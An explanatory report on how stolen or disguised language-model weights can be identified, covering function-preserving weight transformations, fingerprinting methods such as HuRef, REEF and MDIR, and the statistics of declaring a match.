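# Identifying and recovering stolen AI systems after their code or weights have been disguised

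## What can be stolen from an AI system, and what would identifying it mean?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and the software that uses them. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and whoever holds the finished weights can run the model. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To choose each new token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, which have their own weights, to produce a list of numbers h. It then converts h into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, write this last step as softmax(Wh + b), where W and b are also weights and softmax is a function that converts arbitrary scores into probabilities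 that add up to one.

Besides the weights, a thief can target the training code and data used to make them, or the serving code that loads them onto chips and feeds them users' prompts. A thief can also collect the model's outputs, meaning its replies, which leave the owner's premises every time somebody uses the system. What the thief gains, and what an investigator could later recognise, differs a great deal depending on which of these is stolen.

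### Copying weights, code and abilities

Copying the weights gives a thief the finished product without the cost of training it. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model. Xu and colleagues recount that an employee of a business partner with early access had leaked it. Outsiders can also steal weights. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* summarises a report by RAND, a US research organisation, that identifies 38 distinct ways attackers could reach a model's weights, from unpatched software to compromised passwords. RAND also grades defences on a five-level scale. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* relays a Financial Times report of December 2026 that security assessments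 placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3, which may be enough against criminals but could fall short against a capable state.

An AI system's code can be exposed without its weights. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Fortune (2026) put the leak at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files and noted that the Claude model's weights stayed secret. Later that year, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code in a security test, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Code does not contain what a model has learned, so a thief who has only the training code still needs the data and computing power to train a model.

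A thief can also copy a model's abilities without entering the owner's systems, by sending it prompts in bulk and training another model on the replies, which is called distillation. The US National Security Agency, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have accused Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba of doing this on an industrial scale since 2024. CyberScoop reported that the agencies' joint advisory refers to billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. The resulting model has its own weights, so a test that compares weights will normally classify it as unrelated to the model it learned from.

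### From theft to remedy

An owner who wants to recover a stolen model, or at least stop its use, must complete six steps in order: learn of the theft, find a suspect model, gain access to it, show that it comes from the owner's model, prove this to a court, and obtain a remedy that works. Failure at any step ends the attempt, so an owner with a four-in-five chance at each step would complete all six only about one time in four.

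The theft is harder to notice than that of a physical object, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Some companies have relied on the thief to reveal it. Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI told The Washington Times (2024) about a security official at an AI lab who was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. Gladstone's team found this reasoning baffling. The story is second-hand, but the reasoning is flawed regardless, because a government that steals a model for its own use has no reason to enter it in public rankings.

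The technical literature mostly does not cover how to find a suspect model. *SoK*, a survey of methods for tracing language models (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), puts this outside its scope and mentions only some non-technical clues, such as similar performance or a similar number of weights. Nearly every accuracy figure in the field therefore assumes that somebody has already picked the right model to test.

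Investigators can have two main forms of access to a suspect model: weight access ("white-box"), which lets them read its weights, and query access ("black-box"), which lets them only send prompts and read the replies. The thief initially determines which form they get. Publishing the model under a new name gives everyone weight access, while renting it out as an online service gives investigators only query access. *Stemma* (2026) proposes a test that uses only queries and notes that such a test still works when the weights, training data and development history are all unavailable. If the thief runs the model privately, outsiders have neither form of access and cannot test it.

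A successful test shows only where the weights came from. A court must decide whether the suspect's operator took them unlawfully, and a favourable judgment does not by itself remove the copies. After the Claude Code leak, Anthropic tried to pull the material back, but IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) reported that versions of it could still be found online. Anthropic had learned of the leak almost at once, and nobody disputed whose code it was.

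### Descent and resemblance

Shao and colleagues call a model a derivative of another if it inherits a substantial portion of the other's learned weights, and with them its behaviour. This definition covers licensed adaptations as well as stolen copies, because it doesn't depend on how the new developer obtained the weights.

A derivative can differ greatly from its source model. The derivatives in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) include fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular purpose, and models trained on up to trillions of additional tokens. They also include pruned models, which have had parts removed, and larger models whose developers started from a smaller model's weights. Rearranging the weights, which a thief can do without changing the model's replies, does not make a model new either.

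An independent model, by contrast, began from its own random starting weights. Under Zhang and Goldstein's strict use of this definition, two models with different random starts are unrelated even if they train on exactly the same data, while two that share a random start are related even if neither developer copied the other's finished weights. Being related is therefore not quite the same as being copied. Two companies' models will also match if both were built on the same public model. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) therefore distinguishes between models of independent origin, models in the same series, and models with a shared base, whereas most earlier methods gave only a yes-or-no answer.

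An owner who notices that a competitor's chatbot sounds like their own has only weak evidence of theft, because unrelated models often produce similar output. Zhang and Goldstein call this similarity of output homogeneity and distinguish it from homology, which is similarity of weights due to common descent. They cite 2025 work by Jiang and colleagues in which many models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts.

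Two models can also share almost all their weights and behave quite differently, because one of them has been fine-tuned for another task. Even with the weights untouched, an operator can change the replies by placing standing instructions ahead of every user's prompt (a system prompt) or by having the model look up documents before it answers. Query access can still help identify a stolen model. *Stemma* describes a line of methods that choose unusual inputs, close to the point where a model's answer changes from one option to another. Derived models often inherit the fine detail of where those points lie, and independently trained models are less likely to reproduce it. The investigator has to find behaviour that depends on descent and that ordinary good training would not produce anyway.

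### Fingerprints and planted marks

A fingerprint is a measurable trait that a model already has. It may lie in the weights, in the model's internal activity while it processes text, or in its replies to chosen prompts. Shao and colleagues divide fingerprinting into two operations. Extraction reduces the owner's model to a compact description, the fingerprint. Verification compares the suspect model with that description and returns 1 if the suspect has a sufficiently similar trait, and 0 otherwise.

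A planted mark is a trait that the owner deliberately puts into the model to recognise it later. The owner might encode a message in the weights, or train the model to give a peculiar reply to a secret prompt. Altering the model this way takes computing time and may make it slightly worse. The more serious limitation is that the owner cannot add a mark to a copy that has already been stolen. An owner can still extract a fingerprint from the original after discovering the theft.

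Researchers define "fingerprint" differently. Shao and colleagues use it only for natural traits and call planted ones watermarks, while Xu and colleagues use it for both, calling natural ones "intrinsic" and planted ones "invasive". Both kinds of trait differ from a text watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the words a model produces. Text watermarks are used to show that a passage came from a particular model, not to identify who now holds the weights, though Xu and colleagues note that some can do both.

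### Measuring a match

Most tests return a similarity score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a match. Suppose an owner tries a test on nine models whose origins are known. The four derivatives score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the five independent models score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If the owner treats every score above 0.6 as a match, the test catches three of the four derivatives (a true positive rate of 75%) and flags none of the independent models (a false positive rate of 0%). Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the last derivative but also flags the independent model that scored 0.5, so the true positive rate rises to 100% and the false positive rate to 20%.

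The AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a test separates derivatives from independent models without choosing a threshold. If every derivative is paired with every independent model, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the derivative scores higher. The nine models form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The derivative scores higher in 19 of them and lower in one (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 0.95. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

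A test can have a good AUC and still be too weak to support an accusation. Zhang and Goldstein report results on LeaFBench, a collection of 149 models that Shao and colleagues assembled for comparing such tests. One method, REEF, which compares the internal activity of two models, reached an AUC of 0.896. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of independent models, it caught 63% of the derivatives. Even a 1% false positive rate is high for a wide search. An owner who tested 10,000 public models, one of them stolen, would get about 100 false alarms and at most one correct match.

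The p-value for a comparison of two models is the probability that they would be at least this similar if they were independent. If the owner had tested 1,000 independent models and two had scored 0.7 or more, a suspect scoring 0.7 would have a p-value of about 0.002. The trial with nine models is too small to establish a p-value that low. None of its five independent models reached 0.7, but five are too few to reveal something that happens twice in a thousand. Separately trained large models are scarce, which is one reason Zhang and Goldstein use mathematical theory to calculate how likely unrelated weights are to align so closely by chance. The accuracy of that calculation depends on its assumptions about how closely unrelated weights tend to align. A search through 10,000 independent models would find about 20 with p-values of 0.002 or less, so a p-value that low does not mean there is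 a 99.8% probability of theft.

### The demands on a fingerprint

Xu and colleagues set five requirements for both fingerprints and planted marks. The trait must be effective, meaning an investigator can reliably extract and check it. It must also be unique to its source, so that unrelated models do not show it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) adds that this must hold even between models with the same architecture, the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit. Otherwise, a test could flag every model with a popular architecture as stolen.

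The trait must also be robust, meaning that it survives changes a thief or an ordinary developer may later make to the model, such as fine-tuning, pruning or merging it with another model. Robustness is hard to combine with uniqueness, because a test loose enough to recognise a heavily altered derivative is more likely to match an independent model. Shao and colleagues therefore ask for the widest possible gap between the scores of derivatives and those of independent models. They also want the test to be efficient enough to run on many suspect models.

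Harmlessness, the requirement that the model work as well as before, mainly constrains planted marks, since measuring a natural fingerprint does not change the model. The last requirement is that the trait be hard to notice, because a thief who can locate a planted mark can try to remove it. A natural fingerprint adds nothing to the model for a thief to find, but a test that relies on queries can still be noticed. The thief controls the service that receives the prompts, and can block them or alter the replies after recognising them as a test.

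## How can a model's weights change while its behaviour stays the same?

The simplest way to check whether a suspect model is a copy is to compare files. Investigators usually do this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from the entire contents of a file. Identical files always have the same hash. The US standards agency NIST notes that any change to the input will very probably produce a different hash. Altering the last decimal place of one weight out of a hundred billion changes the hash as much as replacing the whole file would.

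A matching hash is excellent evidence of a verbatim copy, but a mismatch is no evidence that a model was developed independently. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) lists hashing among the methods that fail after any change to the weights. An investigator could instead compare the weights one by one and tolerate small differences, but this can also fail because very different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function. A function-preserving change replaces one such set with another.

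### A network with four weights

A very small neural network shows how this works. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by an incoming weight and applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an outgoing weight and adds the two together:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x) + 1·ReLU(−x)

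The incoming weights are (2, −1) and the outgoing weights are (3, 1). At x = 1 the output is 3 × 2 + 0 = 6, and at x = −1 it is 0 + 1 = 1.

Another network has incoming weights (−4, 1) and outgoing weights (0.25, 6):

g(x) = 0.25·ReLU(−4x) + 6·ReLU(x)

It gives the same output as f at every input, including 6 at x = 1 and 1 at x = −1, although all four weights differ. The two hidden units have swapped places, which only changes the order of a sum. The unit that had weights −1 and 1 now has an incoming weight four times as large and an outgoing weight a quarter as large. These changes cancel because ReLU(4z) = 4·ReLU(z). The other unit's incoming weight has halved and its outgoing weight has doubled, which cancel in the same way.

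Multiplying each unit's incoming weight by its outgoing weight gives 6 and −1 for f, and −1 and 6 for g. The networks have the same products in a different order, although comparing their weights position by position would suggest that they have nothing in common. A quantity that a given kind of change cannot alter is called an invariant, and an investigator with access to the weights can compare invariants instead of the weights themselves.

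In a network this small, the match would not be evidence of copying, because any two-unit network of this form built for the same function would have the same two products. Large models have far more products, and models trained from different random starts don't normally end up with the same ones.

### Equivalent weights in a language model

Both changes work in layers of any width. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes a layer's output as the sum of aⱼσ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) over its hidden units j, where σ is an activation function such as ReLU. Reordering the units leaves the sum unchanged. So does multiplying a unit's w and b by a positive number and dividing its a by the same number, provided that multiplying σ's input by a positive number multiplies its output by that number. This rescaling does not work with activation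 functions such as tanh, which level off for large inputs, but reordering still does. A layer with d hidden units has d! possible orderings and d independent scale factors, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). Twenty units already allow about 2.4 quintillion orderings, and the layers of a large language model have thousands of units.

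Many language models use a gated layer, which Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, write as

f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

Here G, U and D are matrices of weights. Ux gives each hidden unit a value, σ(Gx) gives it a gate that controls how much of the value passes, and ⊙ multiplies each value by its gate. D combines the results into the layer's output. Each hidden unit has a row in G, a row in U and a column in D. If π is a matrix that reorders the units, the weights (πG, πU, Dπᵀ) compute the same function as (G, U, D), because the columns of D move with the rows of G and U. Kim (2026) adds in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that multiplying a unit's row in U by a positive number and dividing its column in D by the same number also leaves the function unchanged, as long as G stays the same.

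Language models also have attention layers, through which they draw on earlier tokens. Each layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head uses a query matrix and a key matrix to score how relevant one token is to another. The scores depend only on the product of the two matrices, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the scores unchanged. More generally, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes, multiplying the query matrix by any invertible matrix has no effect on the scores if the key matrix is changed to compensate. Swapping whole heads, with all their matrices, also leaves the layer's output unchanged. How a model encodes token positions may rule out some of these changes, but not simple scaling.

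The vector, or list of numbers, that layers pass to one another can also be rotated without changing the model's behaviour. Redrawing a map with north-east at the top changes every town's coordinates but not the distances between towns. A model's internal vector can be rotated in the same way, provided that the weights writing to it apply the rotation and the weights reading from it undo it. *ConQuR* (2026) explains that the normalisation step commonly found between layers does not interfere, because it depends only on the vector's length. Every layer reads and adds to the same running vector, so the rotation must be the same throughout the model. Zhang and Goldstein contrast this with changes inside the attention layers, which can differ from layer to layer. Unlike reordering, which only moves the original weights around, rotation blends them, so none of them need appear in the result.

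These equivalences are mathematically exact, but rounding in computer calculations can introduce small differences. When Kim rescaled the attention weights of several small text and image classifiers, none of their predictions changed. In the text-generating models Kim also tested, the only effect was in one layer of GPT-2-large, an older OpenAI model, where about one next-token prediction in 2,000 changed.

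Measurements of a model's weights can change even when its predictions don't. Kim rescaled the weights of a sentiment classifier to produce a second version that made identical predictions, then removed 22 attention heads from each version. The heads removed were those that seemed least important by a common measure based on gradients, which describe how the model's error responds to small changes in its weights. Afterwards, one version was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, because rescaling had changed which heads seemed least important. A fingerprint based on such a measure would be just as unreliable.

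No one has a complete list of function-preserving changes for large language models. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) reports a proof that reordering and positive scaling are the only such changes for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, except where two units switch on at exactly the same boundary. Deeper ReLU networks can have others. Zhang and Goldstein list many for the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, but say their list is incomplete. A fingerprint that survives every known change might therefore still fail against one that no one has described.

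Equivalent versions of a model's weights make the same errors, so the gradient never pushes the weights from one version towards another. Zhang and Goldstein argue that, under ideal conditions, a model therefore keeps the arrangement set by its random starting weights, and its derivatives inherit this arrangement. AdamW, a common training algorithm, does not fully meet those conditions, but their test still recognised derivatives trained with it on trillions of additional tokens. A thief can scramble the arrangement without training the model. Tests designed for this try to undo the scrambling before comparing the weights.

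### Ordinary modifications and their cost

Developers also change models in ways that do affect behaviour, though often only slightly. The most common is fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers, and most weights change a little. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this kind of training and found that only 0.6% to 18.8% of the stored weights were unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones. After this training, between 36% and 92% of the stored weights were unchanged.

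An earlier count in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that a higher share of weights, 68.5% to 96%, was unchanged after reinforcement learning. The share was 86% between DeepSeek-V3-Base and its descendant DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two counts cover different models, and the earlier one treated a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001, which can hide real changes to very small weights. The later count in effect required the stored values to be identical.

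Rounding accounts for part of this stability. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), an update must be at least about 1/256 of a weight's size to show up in this format, so a weight of 0.5 has to move by about 0.002. Reinforcement learning updates are usually smaller. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues made the updates larger, most of the apparent stability disappeared. If two models had the same values at 86% of their weight positions, an investigator could easily show that they were related, but reordering the hidden units of one model would make that comparison fail.

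Fine-tuning is often cheap because developers don't have to train all the weights. A popular method, LoRA, keeps a large matrix fixed, trains two thin ones, and adds their product to the original. With a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, developers train 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. Merging the product into the original matrix can still change almost any of its 16.8 million weights.

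Continued pretraining trains a finished model on much more general or specialist text. How much compute this takes relative to the original training depends mainly on how much text the developer adds. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) list the additional tokens used for several models derived from Meta's Llama 2: 370 million for the chatbot Vicuna, 13 billion for a Chinese-language version, 500 billion for the programming model Code Llama and 700 billion for the mathematics model Llemma. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues give 750 billion for Llemma and equate this to 37.5% of Llama 2's training, which implies that Llama 2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. On that basis, Vicuna's extra training took roughly 0.02% of the compute needed to train a model of the same size from scratch, and Code Llama's took about 25%.

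Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, so that the model takes up less memory and runs faster. It changes nearly every stored number but needs no training, only a small sample of data to calibrate the rounding. Weights in a group usually share one scale, so a single large value can make the others much less precise. For example, four bits allow 16 levels. If these are the whole numbers from −8 to 7, the weights 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 7 are rounded to 0, 0, 0 and 7. Rotating the group first can turn it into 3.6, −3.2, −3.7 and 3.5, which are similar in size and so keep more of their precision on a shared scale.

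*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) finds that most competitive 4-bit methods in the research literature begin with a rotation, rescaling or reordering that preserves the model's function. In commercial practice, the largest 4-bit models released in 2025 and 2026 mostly skip this step for their weights, while some other developers' official releases include it.

Some pruning methods set individual weights to zero and keep the matrices the same size. Others remove whole hidden units or layers, so the matrices no longer line up with the original's. Pruning itself takes little computation, though developers often train the smaller model further to restore lost quality. Meta made its Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights by pruning the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, and Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues matched each layer of the smaller models to the layer it came from.

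Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, and can be done without training. If a weight is 0.30 in one model and 0.34 in another, the merged model gets 0.32. This works best for models with a common ancestor, because their hidden units are in the same order. Researchers have also merged separately trained models by first reordering one model's units to match the other's. A thief could use the same kind of reordering to hide a copy. A merged model descends from all its sources, so it may only partly resemble each one.

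A developer can also build a larger model from a smaller one by adding layers or widening existing ones, then training the result further, which accounts for most of the cost. Widening can change even the invariants. In the four-weight network, replacing 3·ReLU(2x) with two copies of 1.5·ReLU(2x) leaves the function unchanged but changes the products from 6 and −1 to 3, 3 and −1. An investigator would have to recognise that two units in the larger network correspond to one in the smaller.

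### Alteration and concealment

Most people who make these changes are not trying to disguise a model. Companies publish models partly so that others can adapt them, and Thakur and Khoury describe fine-tuning, quantising, pruning, merging and renaming as routine steps in the supply of open models, though the ancestry of the results often goes unrecorded. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* examined 56 models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions. If a suspect model's weights differ from the owner's in one of these ways, an investigator can tell what somebody did to the model, but not why or whether they had permission.

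Some alterations, such as shuffling a model's attention heads, are harder to explain innocently. Zhang and Goldstein found no rearrangement inside the attention layers of any model in the LeaFBench collection. If a developer had shuffled the heads of a model without quantising or merging it, an investigator could reasonably ask why. The investigator would have more reason to ask if the developer also claimed to have trained the model from scratch. Liu and colleagues say some developers have made that claim after copying and disguising another model's weights.

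## Can a stolen model be recognised when its weights can be examined?

To identify a disguised copy, an investigator with access to the weights can either measure a property of them that function-preserving changes don't alter, or work out how the thief rearranged them and undo it before comparing them with the original's. Both approaches work very well on the models researchers have tried, but most of those are open models whose developers had no reason to hide where they came from. There is much less evidence about deliberately disguised models.

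### Products of weight matrices

Shao and colleagues describe HuRef, a method from 2024 that multiplies weight matrices together so that rearrangements cancel out. An attention layer's relevance scores depend only on QKᵀ, the product of its query and key matrices. If a thief multiplies Q by an invertible matrix C and K by C⁻ᵀ to compensate, the product stays the same:

(QC)(KC⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = QCC⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

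A thief can also rotate the vector that passes between layers, which turns QKᵀ into PQKᵀPᵀ, where P is the rotation. HuRef handles this by including the embeddings of a sample of tokens, the vectors that represent those tokens when they enter the model. The embeddings have to rotate in the same way, so P cancels too.

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) needs no sample tokens. It uses the singular values of QKᵀ, which measure how much the matrix stretches space along its main directions. A matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1. Swapping the rows moves all its entries, but the singular values stay the same. SELF also uses the eigenvalues of QᵀK, which are unaffected by C for a similar reason. A model's fingerprint consists of the 256 largest singular values and 256 largest eigenvalues from each of the first eight layers, or 4,096 numbers in all. SELF compares two models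 by adding up the differences between their fingerprints. When the researchers reordered a model with 1.3 billion weights, its query weights changed by a total of about 2.7 million, and its fingerprint by 0.005.

Further training is harder to deal with because it changes the products themselves. SELF lists HuRef's scores for several derivatives of Llama 2, with 1 being a perfect match. The score was 0.99 after 370 million additional tokens, 0.50 after 13 billion and 0.23 after 700 billion. Even 0.23 is far above the average of 0.003 that *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports for unrelated models. An investigator who required a score of 0.5 would miss the derivative that scored 0.23, but one who had first tested some unrelated models would probably notice it.

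SELF treats a distance below 24 as a match, so the same derivatives, at distances of 0.9, 1.2 and 12.7, all matched. Zhang and colleagues chose this threshold after finding that related models were at distances of up to 21 and unrelated ones at 34.5 or more. A version of Llama 2 pruned from 7 billion weights to 1.3 billion was at 23.3, just close enough to count as a match.

### The spread of weights from layer to layer

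*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler measurement, the standard deviation of the weights, which is how widely they spread around their average. The researchers calculate it for each of the four attention matrices in every layer, so a model with 32 layers yields four sequences of 32 numbers. They rescale each sequence to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then correlate it with the corresponding sequence from the other model. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its sequences to the same length by interpolation.

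Reordering the weights in a matrix doesn't change their spread, and further training usually changes it little. When this spread was plotted, Llama 3.1 70B and a version that Nvidia had fine-tuned produced virtually identical curves. The curve also largely survived when Alibaba expanded a small Qwen model into a larger one with a different design.

However, models with separate origins can also have similar patterns. In a comparison of 12 models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7, and some within the Qwen family reached 0.9. A high correlation could therefore reflect similar design and training rather than copying. The rescaling also removes only a factor that all layers share. A thief could alter the pattern by changing the scale of some layers more than others, without affecting the model's replies.

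*Who Built This Model?* (2026) measures the overall size of each matrix, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Weights average close to zero, so for a matrix of fixed dimensions this is nearly proportional to their standard deviation. The main addition is to measure the feed-forward matrices as well as the attention matrices. On more than 110 pairs of models, this method separated independent models from models of different sizes in the same series, while the two groups' scores overlapped under Yoon and colleagues' method. Pairs drawn from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations from the same company, averaged 0.479, between the typical scores of the two groups. The scale is continuous, so a middling score does not show how much of the resemblance is due to copying.

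For models of identical shape, the paper adds a finer measure that compares the directions in which their matrices stretch space most. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on increasing shares of a set of example instructions. On this measure, similarity to the original fell from 0.976 with a tenth of the examples to 0.889 with all of them, and Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 0.814. Earlier methods scored all these versions at 0.997 or higher. The new measure can help an investigator estimate how heavily someone has modified a copy.

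### Activity inside the model

Other tests run both models and compare their internal vectors. REEF usually uses 200 prompts and records the vector at one layer for the last token of each. Because the two models may arrange their vectors differently, REEF first calculates how similar the vectors for each pair of prompts are within each model. It then scores how well the two resulting tables agree. Rotating all of a model's vectors in the same way leaves its table unchanged.

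*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* found that the formula for this score, called centred kernel alignment, can greatly exaggerate similarity. Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular, so each is similar only to itself. Both tables then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they agree even though the vectors are unrelated. Two sets of 200 random vectors, each with 8,192 entries, scored 0.976. A corrected formula reduced the score to 0.001.

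Even with the correction, unrelated models can score highly because independently trained models often represent the same prompts as similar. Seven unrelated models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. Qwen3-1.7B was closer to the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.685, than to its own instruction-tuned version, at 0.674. In a larger trial with the usual formula, all 672 unrelated pairs scored above REEF's threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold would remove many of these false alarms but would also miss some derivatives, because the two groups' scores overlap.

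Liu and colleagues (2026) use a technique from brain imaging to find groups of neurons that become active together. They identify 64 groups in each of the two models being compared, then check whether any group's activity rises and falls in step with that of a group in the other model over ten passages of text. The method works for models of different sizes and architectures. However, it also counts Qwen models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights as relatives because they belong to the same series. An owner who wants to prove copying therefore needs to rule out similar training as the cause of a match.

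*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* proposes measuring how much the internal vector changes from one layer to the next. If a layer changes (3, 4) to (3, 5), the change has length 1 and the original vector has length 5, so the relative change is 0.2. For each layer and prompt, the method records this figure, its difference from the previous layer's figure, and the total distance the vector has moved since it entered the model. All three depend only on lengths, which rotation doesn't affect.

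The researchers tested this on 56 models from seven families, using two models from each family as sources. At a threshold of 0.5, the method correctly classified all 98 related and all 672 unrelated pairs. HuRef's products gave no false alarms at the same threshold but missed about 6% of related pairs. The new method is a clear improvement on REEF, but it gives only a similarity score, not the probability that a match is due to chance.

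### An exact p-value from shuffled units

Zhu and colleagues obtain such a probability by using the fact that a model's hidden units have no natural order. Random starting weights make every order equally likely, and the usual training algorithms treat all units alike. If the units had started in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order. Training was therefore exactly as likely to produce a shuffled copy of the finished model as the model itself. The investigator can make any number of these copies without training anything.

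The simplest version of the test measures the similarity between the owner's model and the suspect model, then shuffles the units of the owner's model 99 times and measures it again after each shuffle. If the suspect is independent, the original order has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the highest of the 100 scores. If the suspect is an ordinary derivative, its units are still in the owner's order, so the original order should score highest, giving a p-value of 0.01. Smaller p-values need more shuffles, and a p-value of one in a billion would need about a billion.

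To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in a layer of the owner's model with a similar unit in the suspect, choosing the pairs so that their total similarity is as high as possible. For independent models, the result is a random pairing. For an ordinary derivative, the first unit tends to pair with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the pairs follow this order:

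r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference in position between unit i and its partner. If only the third and fourth of five units have swapped places, r = 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.9. With thousands of units, even a modest correlation is very unlikely to arise by chance, and a standard formula converts it into a p-value. Fisher's method can then combine the p-values from separate layers. For example, two layers with p-values of 0.01 give a combined p-value of about 0.001.

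The researchers applied this test to all 210 pairs of 21 public models that share a 7-billion-weight architecture. All 69 related pairs had negligible p-values. For Llama 2 and Llemma, the mathematics model that by their count had 750 billion tokens of additional training, the p-value was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the software to represent. By contrast, the pair of Llama 2 and its independently trained predecessor, Llama, had p-values of 0.60 and 0.25 in two versions of the test.

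Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, yet its next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independent models did.

The guarantee against false accusations depends on how the owner trained their own model, and does not require trusting the suspect model's developer. The test can still miss copies. If a thief shuffles the hidden units after copying the model, the pairs no longer follow the original order and the test will probably find nothing.

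### Matching units that a thief has moved

Zhu and colleagues designed another test for this situation. In a gated layer, a thief who moves a hidden unit must move its row in both the gate matrix G and U, the matrix whose values the gates control, or the model will stop working properly.

The investigator runs some text through both models and pairs their units twice, once using the activity from G and once using the activity from U. If a thief moved unit 5 to position 812, both pairings should match 5 with 812. For independent models, there is no reason for the two pairings to agree. The test measures how well the pairings agree, so reordering the units does not affect the result.

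Unlike the shuffling test, this test has not been proven to give true p-values. The researchers instead ran it on the 141 independent pairs among their 21 models. For independent pairs, true p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the results nearly were. However, the models come from only six families, so the 141 pairs are repeated comparisons of the same 15 pairs of families, not separate trials. All 69 related pairs scored below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸.

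The researchers also trained two models with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The matching test gave scores of 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027 at four stages of training. The last score would count as a match at the 5% threshold common in other sciences. One score that low among four is not very surprising, but it shows why an accusation needs a far stricter threshold. Known derivatives had such small scores that a stricter threshold would still have caught all of them.

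The test can also show which parts of a model someone has reused. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning an 8-billion-weight model, which reduced the hidden units in each layer from 14,336 to 8,192. In the first layer, the surviving units came from throughout the larger model's layer rather than from one block. A comparison of Mistral 7B with StripedHyena, a model of a different design, showed that the two probably share their embeddings and some attention matrices.

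### Recovering a rotation

Zhang and Goldstein compare the models' embeddings in a method called MDIR. Let E be the owner's table of embeddings, with one row per token. If a thief rotates the model's internal vector and trains the model further, the new table is

E′ = EUᵀ + N

where U is the rotation and N is the change caused by training. The investigator knows E and E′ but not U. The best estimate is the rotation that brings E as close as possible to E′, which they can find by splitting the matrix E′ᵀE into a rotation and a stretch and keeping the rotation.

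This calculation produces an estimated rotation even for unrelated models, so the investigator has to judge whether the estimate is meaningful. If the suspect model is an ordinary derivative of the original, the estimated rotation should be close to zero, because further training barely changes a model's internal coordinates.

Rotating the whole model does not change its error, so the gradient does not move the weights in that direction, just as the steepest way down a hill crosses the contour lines at right angles. Let θ(t) be the model's weights after a rotation by angle t, and let L be its error. Since L(θ(t)) is constant, its derivative ∇L · θ′(t) is zero, so the gradient ∇L has no component in the direction of the rotation.

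AdamW scales each weight's update separately, so its steps do not follow the gradient exactly and the coordinates may drift a little. Any drift was too small to hide the heavily retrained derivatives that MDIR recognised.

Zhang and Goldstein also checked that MDIR detects shared weights rather than shared training data. They trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. Models matched clearly if they had the same starting weights and did not match otherwise, regardless of whether they were trained on the same data.

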